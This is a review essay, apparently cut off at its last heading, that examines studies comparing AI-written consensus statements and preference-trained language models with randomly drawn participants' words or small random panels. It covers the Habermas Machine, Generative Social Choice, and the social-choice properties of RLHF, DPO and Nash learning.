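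Halpern and colleagues designed an algorithm that shows new participants the comments that look promising from earlier votes. They tested it on 13 sets of comments from Polis, selecting five, seven or ten comments each time. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. The algorithm passed a stricter test of representation in 83 per cent of cases, whereas selecting comments by engagement passed in 62 per cent, even with everyone's votes on every comment. Halpern and colleagues did not include a random selection, so it is unknown how often one would pass.

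Another option is to draw people at random and have them vote on every comment. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, calculates how many people are needed to find a selection that meets justified representation for the whole population. In the worst case, this number grows at least with the cube of the number of comments selected, and one known method needs roughly the fourth power. Doubling the selection from five comments to ten could require 8 to 16 times as many people. Real votes on local budgets required fewer people than the worst case. This approach would work best with a few dozen comments, because very few people will read 300.

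### Empty comments and floods

In most of these tests, the pool contained sincere attempts to answer the question. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) examined pools that did not, using about 17,000 simulations in which software agents submitted arguments, endorsed them and voted. They compared random selection with their own rule, which ranks arguments by endorsements and by links that mark one argument as supporting or rebutting another. For each method, they measured how many of the reasons in circulation each voter saw.

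When every argument contained a reason, the rule and random selection did not differ significantly. There was little room for improvement, since the rule's selections were only about 3.5 percentage points below the best possible result. The rule placed varied reasons earlier in the list, which matters if people stop reading halfway. Its selections also had 3.3 times as many endorsements, but this is to be expected because random selection ignores endorsements.

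The rule gained an advantage in coverage over a random draw once some submissions gave no reasons, and the advantage grew as the number of such submissions increased. A random draw selects them in proportion to their share of all submissions. Real consultations receive many of them, so removing them before the draw would make the baseline stronger and fairer.

However, when near-identical arguments flooded the pool, the random selection covered more reasons than the rule did. In one version of the rule, a flood cut coverage from 81 to 34 per cent. With an adjustment for the number of distinct authors, coverage fell only to 44 per cent. The random selection probably did better because a coalition can endorse its own arguments and so push them above their share of the pool, whereas endorsements don't affect a random draw.

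A lottery is still vulnerable to people who submit many comments each. Drawing authors first, and then one comment from each, removes the incentive to submit extra comments as long as nobody can register twice. A coalition of a quarter of the participants would then get about a quarter of the places.

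## Do AI-written summaries represent people better than their own words drawn at random?

A lottery or an algorithm that selects comments can only reproduce what somebody has written, but a language model can write something new, such as a compromise that nobody has written down. In the earlier example of 100 people who each have a pet project, a good summary could state the second choice they all share.

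*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what a written summary can add and lose. Three people in the UK gave their views on whether the country should lower its speed limits. One was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools. A language model then wrote that current limits are appropriate, but the country should enforce them more strictly in places such as school areas and teach people about the effects of driving too fast.

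None of the three had written this statement, though all of them might accept it. But it omits two people's demand for at least some lower limits. It mentions pollution but not deaths, and doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The model added the proposal to educate drivers. A randomly drawn quotation from one of the three would have kept that person's demand and reasons but left out the other two.

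### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, the best-known system of this kind, on more than 5,000 people in the UK. In groups of about five, each person wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. One language model wrote many candidate statements for the group, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picked the most promising. The members then ranked those statements and criticised the winner in writing. The system then produced revised versions. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which is old by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to how well today's systems write.

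In the main comparison, each of 75 six-person groups had one member, chosen by lottery, act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 per cent longer, and people rated longer statements higher, but its lead in endorsement remained after adjusting for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

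The mediator was chosen at random, but had read everyone's opinion and had a financial incentive to please the whole group. The comparison therefore shows who writes the better synthesis, but not whether a synthesis is better than a quotation.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave each side, by placing every text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, the same as a random draw would give on average. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, which is more than a random draw would give. The machine was also more consistent. In a group split four to one, two random opinions leave out the lone dissenter 60 per cent of the time, whereas 96 per cent of the machine's statements fell within the range of the members' positions. However, a text's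 place on this line only shows which side it leans towards, and a statement can lean towards the minority without giving any of its reasons.

People may also endorse a statement that does not represent them well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up from the team behind the machine, describes its aim as finding "common ground", or claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but may not deeply believe. Some critics reject the aim itself. According to a review in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may fundamentally conflict with deliberation.

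A further difficulty is that the process changed people's opinions. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of AI statements, and their groups did not move closer to agreement. That experiment used people's own words, but it was designed to test whether reading them would reduce disagreement.

Persuasion makes the ratings harder to interpret, because someone who has moved towards a statement will find it more representative. In two-thirds of cases, participants said the final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written at the start. So their own words are an imperfect standard, especially when they had only five minutes to write them. But in 30 per cent of cases, participants also said their view had moved closer to the group's. Ratings from people who took no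 part in the discussion would avoid this problem.

### Against one random opinion

The earlier study by Bakker and colleagues comes closest to testing a summary against a random participant's words. In groups of four, each person wrote an opinion, and a forerunner of the Habermas Machine wrote three statements for the group. Everyone then rated these statements and the other three members' anonymous opinions. A person's average rating of the other opinions is the expected rating of one drawn at random.

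Bakker and colleagues found that the average AI statement beat the average opinion 78 per cent of the time. When they compared each person's favourite statement with that person's favourite opinion, the statement still won 65 per cent of the time. On topics unlike those in the model's training data, the figures were 76 and 59.5 per cent.

The 78 per cent figure is higher than the rate at which a single statement would beat a single opinion, because averaging three ratings removes some of the noise. *Generative Social Choice* reports both comparisons for a similar test. AI statements won 87 per cent of the time when the researchers averaged three of each, and 74.5 per cent when they compared one with one. The gap is almost exactly what one would expect if averaging divides independent, normally distributed noise by √3. By the same arithmetic, the 78 per cent in Bakker and colleagues' study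 corresponds to about 67 per cent for one statement against one random opinion.

That is still a clear lead, but its cause is uncertain. The AI statements addressed the whole group, while people had written what they themselves thought. Bakker and colleagues did not match the texts for length, and they acknowledge that the AI statements may have won partly because they were better written.

Another of their tests shows that the statements depended on what people had said. For some statements, they gave the model only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

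The comparison in *Generative Social Choice* is weaker evidence because no people rated the statements. GPT-4o wrote them and also predicted the ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The predictions do suggest that a synthesis may be most useful for raising the lowest rating in a group. In random groups of four, a single AI statement had a higher minimum predicted rating than all four members' own statements 61 per cent of the time. A statement no better than another person's would have done so only 20 per cent of the time.

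### Five statements for a hundred people

One statement often can't represent people who disagree. The main experiment in *Generative Social Choice* therefore produced five statements about abortion policy from the survey answers of 100 US residents. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Group people with similar views, and have GPT-4o write a statement that each group might accept.
2. Predict how everyone would rate each statement, and keep the one with the highest predicted rating from its 20th-keenest supporter.
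3. Assign it to its 20 keenest supporters and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If the writing and predictions were perfect, this method would guarantee balanced justified representation. To test it in practice, the researchers surveyed 100 new people, whom they also matched to the statements in equal groups of 20. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

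Matching contributes a lot to this result. Someone who rates five statements 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 gives an average rating of 2.6, but may count as a 6 after matching. In the survey, the average rating was 2.74 across all the statements people saw, but 5.31 for the statements assigned to them. Matching would also raise the ratings for five random quotations, so the 84 per cent can't be compared with the rating of a single quotation.

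The researchers compared their procedure with a simpler one, in which a single prompt had GPT-4o read all the answers and write five statements. Matched in the same way, these statements satisfied 78 people out of 100, six fewer than the elaborate procedure. Nobody knows how many more people either procedure would have satisfied than people's own words drawn at random.

This would have been easy to test. Each of the original 100 participants had also summarised their own position in three sentences, and the researchers could have added five of these summaries, drawn at random, to the second survey. The participants' answers are public, so someone else could still do this.

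*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) introduces a successor called PROSE, which works from ordinary text instead of a detailed survey. An organiser sets a total length, and PROSE determines how many statements to write. Each group of people controls a share of the words proportional to its size, so with 80 people and 160 words, a group of 20 can claim 40 words.

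They tested PROSE on three sets of drug reviews and one set of comments about the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, estimated on a scale of 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement fitted them. The table shows the average scores for PROSE and two simpler methods.

| Source of opinions | PROSE | One AI call that read the texts | One AI call that read none of them |
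|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control reviews, extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

The last column is a control in which the model knew only the topic and the word limit and had to guess what people thought. On the obesity drug, it did better than the same model after reading all 80 reviews, and scored not far below PROSE. A summary can therefore seem representative even if it uses nothing from the participants.

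The study's other two baselines were also AI-written statements. A 160-word baseline of randomly drawn reviews would have shown whether PROSE beats the participants' own words.

### Minority views in summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined the loss of minority views on a larger scale. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion, rated how well the summary represented it, and scored the summary's informativeness, neutrality and usefulness for policy. They also compared the summary with another AI summary.

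The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries from 18 language models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they stopped improving once a language model had about 100 opinions to summarise. The small model compared each summary only with the opinions that went into it, so the scores don't show whether a summary of 100 random opinions would represent the other 200 equally well.

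To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When software instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the larger gaps.

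The two definitions covered mostly different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written fairly common opinions, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Some people with rare ideas, such as one who used AI to help brew kombucha, did not think of themselves as a minority.

The small model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48, although the figure for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the judge is worse at recognising hesitant or unusual opinions in a summary.

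Even if the gap is entirely real, it does not show that random quotations would serve minorities better. Five random quotations will more often than not leave out a view held by 10 per cent of people, but will almost always include one held by the other 90 per cent. Random quotations would give the minority its fair share on average, but a reader sees only one draw. The study's randomly chosen groups don't settle the question either, because they changed which opinions the judge considered, not the summaries.

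### When a model also writes the opinions

In all of these studies, people wrote the opinions themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents can also write them. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for everyone, and ranks the proposals. A voting rule then determines the winning statement.

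Low and colleagues turned the opinions in each discussion into vectors, or lists of numbers, and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes, without being asked by the user, had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two opinions is 2(1 − similarity), so the average squared distance was about 27 per cent smaller for the unprompted opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

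The most likely explanation is that the agents filled gaps in their notes with what a language model typically generates on the topic. Agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, produced opinions with a similarity of 0.747, so the pattern does not seem specific to one model. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

The evidence is still limited, with 766 unprompted opinions but only 33 from interviews. Users who were interviewed may have had more unusual views, or chosen topics on which people differ more. The opinions were also not compared with ones that users had written themselves. But users are unlikely to correct this kind of narrowing, since only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted.

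If a model narrows the opinions at this stage, no later step can recover what it left out. A random draw from the agents' opinions would be just as narrow, so the baseline has to use what people said or wrote themselves. The narrowing could even make a final statement look better, because similar opinions are easier to represent.

Low and colleagues also compared ten methods of producing the final statement in ten discussions. For each agent, an AI judge read the user's profile and the agent's opinion, then chose between a method's statement and one from a single AI call. A method's representativeness is the share of these comparisons that it won. Actionability, scored from 1 to 5, measures how close the statement is to a policy someone could carry out. Two judges, a GPT model and a Claude model, scored everything. Three of the ten methods are enough to show the pattern.

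| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI call | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One AI call, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability conflict. A statement that stays close to what everyone shares tends to be generic, while one that names a deadline or a responsible body will put some people off. The conflict is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which model scores the statements. In the GPT model's scores, the specific statement represented agents much worse than the ordinary AI call did. In the Claude model's scores, it was nearly as representative as Habermolt's own method and almost twice as actionable.

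None of the ten methods drew one person's opinion at random. Such an opinion might well be specific but unpopular, so a random draw should be scored on both specificity and popularity.

### The missing control

Only two of the comparisons described here used a random participant's own words to judge how well an AI text represented people.

| Study | What the AI text competed with | Random participant's words? |
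|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | The other group members' opinions | Yes, as an average |
| Tessler and colleagues | A human mediator's statement | No |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | Other AI summaries | No |
| *Generative Social Choice*, survey | Five statements from one AI call | No |
| *Generative Social Choice*, simulation | A random peer's statement | Yes, but a model predicted the ratings |
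| Boehmer and colleagues | Four other sets of AI statements | No |
| Low and colleagues | Statements from other AI methods | No |

A proper test would compare a summary with the words of randomly drawn participants, quoted in full until they reach the summary's length. At the average lengths in the Habermas Machine study, one AI statement is about as long as two participants' opinions, and 500 words would fit seven or eight opinions. If the last quotation is too long, the organiser should cut it at the end of a sentence, because replacing it with a shorter one would favour people who write little.

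New people from the same population should then rate both pages, in random order and without knowing where either came from. They should write down their own opinion first, then judge how well each page captures it and whether anything important is missing. Each rater should see a different draw of quotations, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. If people's true preference were as slight as the 56 to 44 split between the Habermas Machine and its human mediators, the test would need about 540 raters for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

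Blinding will be imperfect, since spelling mistakes and changes of voice reveal which text is quoted. A third page could contain the same quotations with only the spelling and grammar corrected. A fourth could be a summary by a model that has read none of the comments, as in the PROSE experiments.

If the summary beat the corrected quotations, it would be adding something besides fluent prose. If it beat only the uncorrected ones, correcting people's writing would achieve much the same. If the summary written without any comments did as well as the one based on them, the consultation would have contributed nothing that the raters could detect.

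The summary might also win overall but lose among people with minority views. It would then be a good account of what most people think, and organisers could print quotations from the minority beside it. A tie would be a reason to prefer the quotations, because readers can trace each one to a participant and don't have to trust a model's wording. If the quotations won, an official with time for only one page would learn more about the public from seven or eight randomly chosen replies than from a summary of every reply.

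## Does training on more people's feedback beat training on a small panel?

An official can check a summary against the comments it came from, but nobody can trace a chatbot's answer back to the comparisons made by the thousands of raters who helped train it, because each comparison slightly affects every answer. Developers generally want as many comparisons as they can afford. Whether a small random panel would serve the public just as well depends partly on who the raters are. It also depends on how the training combines their comparisons, which stays the same when only the raters change.

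### Pooled comparisons work like an election

RLHF gives each possible answer a score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater's choice between answers x and y depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance that x beats y = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of x − score of y)))

The developer finds the scores that make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible, then trains the model to write high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. DPO is a way to do the same thing without a separate scoring step.

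The best-fitting scores predict the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had. If raters compare every pair equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by how often they won. A Borda count ranks options on ballots the same way, giving each option one point for every other option that a voter ranks below it. Neither calculation uses the raters' identities, so in preference training 100 comparisons from one person count as much as one comparison from each of 100 people.

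An example with five people and three colours comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three | Blue | Red | Green |

A majority puts blue first, but if everyone compares every pair, red gets the highest score because it wins seven of its ten comparisons, while blue wins six and green wins two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. When asked for its favourite colour after RLHF, the model almost always output "red". When they left green out of the training comparisons, it almost always output "blue".

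Red could still be the right answer. Suppose each person values a first choice at 1, a second choice at s, and a third choice at 0. Red is then worth 2 + 3s in total and blue is worth 3, so red is better whenever s is more than 1/3. The comparisons contain no information about s. Green's influence on the result is harder to defend, because a developer could change which of two good answers wins by adding a bad one.

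A random panel has the same problem if its comparisons go through the same training. Blue can win only if more than two-thirds of the panel put it first. With 51 people drawn from a large population that is split like the five in the table, red would win about 80 per cent of the time and blue about 13 per cent, with ties making up the rest. If the same panel voted between red and blue, blue would win about 93 per cent of the time. In this example, the method of combining the comparisons matters far more than the number of people.

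### What pooling can cost on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction such methods can lose. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the trained model.

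People in this model sometimes choose the answer they like less, particularly when they have only a slight preference. The number β measures how reliably they choose the better one. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, achieves exactly this limit. It searches for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any competing model. RLHF has higher distortion, but it can't exceed the square of the limit if there is no restriction on how far training can move the model. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same distortion.

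| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose that 9 per cent of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 91 per cent value it at 0 and all others at 0.04. With β at 5, every pair of answers splits the raters almost exactly in half, so the comparisons give no reason to choose one answer over another, however many raters there are. Yet the minority's answer has an average utility of 0.09, about two and a half times that of any other.

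A small panel could in principle avoid this loss. If one person compares the same two answers many times, and the choices vary independently, how often they pick an answer indicates how strongly they prefer it. In the example, members of the minority would choose their answer 99 times in 100, while the others would reject it only 55 times in 100. Gölz and colleagues point out that with enough such comparisons from one person, a developer could work out that person's utilities, apart from a constant. Fifty people who each make hundreds of comparisons might be more useful than a million who each make one, provided the developer records who made which comparison. Real people may repeat their previous answer, though, and it would be simpler to ask them how much they care.

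RLHF can do much worse when the developer limits how far training can move the model. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and raters nearly always compare c with one of the other two. Most people love c, see a little value in a and none in b, but a tiny minority wants only b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority's choices make b win slightly more often than a, so b gets a higher score. If the original model almost never writes c, training mainly shifts it from a towards b, which is worthless to nearly everyone. The average utility of a can be about 9 times that of b when β is 5, and about 640 times when β is 10. Nash learning avoids this mistake, and its distortion stays within the limit given above, whatever restriction the developer sets.

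The example depends on raters comparing answers that the model rarely writes. Developers often have raters compare the model's own answers instead, and it is not known whether RLHF can do as badly in that case.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having users choose between anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues note that its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking can depend heavily on which models people compare.

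### Answering as a random person would

Random dictatorship is a very different way to train a model. For each question, a lottery picks one person, and the model gives the answer that person would prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this rule assuming linear utilities, where a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. For a decision about who should receive a kidney, the features include the years of life gained and the time spent waiting, and people differ in the weights they give them.

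Random dictatorship is still strategy-proof when utilities are linear, but it is no longer the only reasonable rule with this property. A separate majority vote on each question is also strategy-proof, because linearity rules out many of the preferences that Gibbard's theorem allows.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can use one set of parameters, without a separate model of every person, to give each person the same expected utility as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. This is possible because a language model can answer at random. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, the model can give the two answers in those proportions. Its odds on a particular question may differ from the lottery's, but averaged over all questions, each person does as well as under the lottery.

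They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF comes close to this rule if people use the model for the kinds of question it was trained on. The model then has the same average effect as one that answers each question by drawing a rater who judged it and repeating that rater's choice. If raters never make mistakes, and each rater's share of the comparisons is the same on every question, the result is a random dictatorship in which each rater's chance of being drawn equals that share.

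This differs from the Borda result, in which the highest-scoring answer wins outright, because the two analyses describe different stages of training. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the model uses the fitted scores as odds, so an answer preferred by 60 per cent of raters appears 60 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues include the later step, which pushes the model towards whichever answer scores highest. Real systems probably lie in between, because developers limit how far this step can go.

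If pooled RLHF behaves roughly like a weighted random dictatorship, the composition of the rater pool matters more than its size. Ten times as many comparisons from the same self-selected raters would leave the weights unchanged. If a small panel were drawn at random and each member made the same number of comparisons, everyone in the population would have equal weight on average over many draws.

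### Why the worst case has no limit

In the metric model, the expected total distance between people and the option chosen by random dictatorship is at most three times that of the best option. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that its worst-case loss is unbounded with linear utilities. The two results are compatible because their assumptions and measures differ.

Suppose 100 people are choosing between two options, A and B. One person would gain 100 units of utility if A won instead of B, and each of the other 99 would lose one unit, so A is better overall by one unit. Random dictatorship picks B 99 per cent of the time. On Wojtowicz and colleagues' scale, where a coin flip scores zero, always choosing A scores +0.5 and random dictatorship scores −0.49.

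If we treat the same gains and losses as differences in distance, A and B must be at least 100 units apart, because A is 100 units closer than B for one person. By the triangle inequality, each of the other 99 people must be at least 49.5 units from B and 50.5 from A. If everyone is as close as possible, the total distance is 4,999.5 for A and 5,000.5 for B. Choosing B is still a mistake, but it raises the total distance by only 0.02 per cent.

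The metric model assumes that people who are nearly indifferent between two distant options are poorly served whichever one wins. Gölz and colleagues point out that it also implies that if one person likes both x and y, and a second person likes x, then the second person must also like y. That may be reasonable for tax rates, but two people who enjoy the same joke may well want different medical advice, so the bound of 3 is probably too optimistic for a general-purpose chatbot.

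### Tests on real preferences

The unbounded loss arises only when a small group with very strong preferences opposes a large, nearly indifferent majority. To see how much random dictatorship loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's preferences from their recorded choices on four topics, then calculated how well each rule would serve them. They did not train a language model. The loss in the table is the share of the best possible improvement over a coin flip that random dictatorship fails to achieve.

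| Subject | Average gap between majority and minority | New choices predicted correctly | Loss under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 88% | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | 60 points | 75% | 26.0% |
| Distribution of donated food | 52 points | 80% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (whom a car should spare) | 41 points | 60% | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship lost less when people agreed more. In the language model case, which is the closest to preference training, it achieved about three-quarters of the possible improvement for 2,387 raters.

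The Moral Machine figure deserves less confidence than the others. On a standard measure of probability forecasts, the estimated preferences predicted new choices worse than giving every choice 50/50 odds. Errors in the estimates can make people appear to disagree more than they do, which would exaggerate the loss. The food data came from only 19 people.

Averages also hide harm to individuals. In the language model data, random dictatorship, RLHF, and even the rule with the highest average all left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Utility varied least between people under random dictatorship in all four datasets. A designer can instead set a minimum utility for everyone and choose the best model that meets it, but the average falls as the minimum rises.

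There is also some theoretical support for small panels. If a developer knows the preferences of N randomly chosen people and picks the best model for them, the expected loss to the whole population shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, the rate at which an opinion poll's error shrinks. This guarantee requires a sample that represents the population.

### Majority winners and proportional shares

Nash learning and random dictatorship correct different faults in RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces a maximal lottery, the voting rule that no opponent can beat on average. If one option wins every head-to-head majority vote, this rule always chooses it. In their experiment, a version of Nash learning made the small Gemma model answer "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When three equal groups had preferences under which every colour lost to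 another, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both methods can ignore a minority completely. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, an unrestricted model will always give the first, and a two-point shift in opinion would reverse its behaviour. They propose population-proportional alignment, under which an answer's probability must be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship meets this standard perfectly, because it makes each answer's probability equal to that share.

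However, pooled comparisons do not always reveal people's favourites. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but now A is nobody's favourite. No method can distinguish these two populations using only anonymous comparisons. This problem does not affect the result about pooled RLHF, because that result concerns questions with only two possible answers. Asking a small panel for its favourites would solve the problem.

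Kim and colleagues work with the comparisons anyway. For each answer, they find the other answer it does worst against and take the share of people who prefer it in that comparison. The share of people who rank it first can't be larger than this, because they would prefer it to any other answer. The method then gives each answer a probability in proportion to its share from that worst comparison. In the colour example, these shares are 60 per cent for blue, 40 per cent for red and zero for green, the same as the shares of first choices.

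The table applies each rule to the colour example and to the earlier case of 100 people who each have a pet project and share a second choice.

| Rule | Five people and three colours | 100 pet projects and a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Red | The compromise |
| Nash learning | Blue | The compromise |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60%, red 40% | Always a pet project |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Blue 60%, red 40% | The compromise about half the time |

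RLHF looks much better in the second example, because second choices count towards an answer's score.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional and also always choose the option that wins every majority vote, so their method has a setting that trades one aim against the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films recommended by RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the most proportional version of the new method. But RLHF gave no chance to some films that were somebody's favourite, while the new method gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. Groups that misreported their preferences raised their favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, but only about 0.1 points under an intermediate setting of the new method.

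The conflict was weaker for a three-billion-parameter language model trained to answer ordinary requests in different styles. The proportional version won 84.0 per cent of comparisons with the original model and DPO won 84.8 per cent, while the guaranteed share rose from 38 to 50 per cent. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, supplied the preferences and classified the answers, so this is only weak evidence about what people would prefer.

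### 145 raters against 1,394

An experiment in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* directly compares a small panel with a much larger pool. The paper uses PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries chatted with language models and scored their answers. PRISM includes the raters' age, religion, education and other characteristics, which few such datasets do. The paper uses LEXIMIN, the quota lottery used for citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel that matches US adults on seven characteristics. The panel had 145 people, the most that could meet the quotas.

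They used DPO to train four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The first learned from the panel's comparisons and the second from everyone's. The third also learned from everyone's, but with each rater weighted by their chance of selection for the panel. The fourth learned from a subset of raters labeled in PRISM as representative of the US.

To judge the results, they used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average.

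| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes through the data | Models beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on the panel's feedback beat the model trained on everyone's feedback 61.8 per cent of the time, despite using a tenth of the data. The panel's model did better at both one and three billion parameters, and its advantage grew with size. The researchers conclude that demographically representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values.

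The weighted model's results cast doubt on that explanation. The researchers prove that its training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If demographic balance were the main cause of the panel's lead, the weighted model should have done nearly as well as the panel's model, but it beat the unweighted model only 52.0 per cent of the time. Balance may account for that small gain, but most of the panel's lead probably has another source.

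Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel, and a different 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. The confidence interval of 60.2 to 63.4 per cent reflects only variation in the AI judge's rankings. The tests on smaller models probably used the same panel, in which case they don't rule out luck either.

Repetition is another possible explanation. All the models received the same number of training updates, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the full pool's model only twice. The two models that repeated a small dataset also took the top two places. These models had changed more during training, so the researchers retrained them with fewer updates until the amount of change matched. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly, which weakens this explanation, but the panel's model still went through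 its data about 12 times.

The panel's training gave every rater equal weight, while the unweighted pool gave more weight to people who had made more comparisons. This difference matters less than it might seem to, because the weighted pool also corrected for it and gained little.

It is also unclear which public the panel represents. Only 56 of the 145 members lived in the United States, and 27 lived in Britain. A British graduate aged 40 could fill a place meant for an American one, though the two may disagree about guns or health care. The model's success on an American list of principles is therefore hard to attribute to American views.

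A further doubt is that GPT-5.2 judged the answers and no people rated them. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, but this shows only that it was consistent. It may have rewarded clarity and politeness more than agreement with the public's principles, especially as the models had received no other training in conversation. Longer answers won 53.7 per cent of the time, a bias too small to explain the result.

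The researchers did not report a model trained on 145 raters drawn uniformly at random from the pool. That panel would have had about the same amount of data and as much repetition, but no quotas. If it had also beaten the full pool about 62 per cent of the time, the demographic balance would have contributed nothing. Several random panels would also have shown how much results vary between draws. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that a model trained on 145 people's feedback can match or beat one trained on 1,394 people's, at least according to an AI judge, but not that the quotas were the reason. Even a uniformly random panel would have represented PRISM's volunteers rather than the American public.

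### Getting more from each rater

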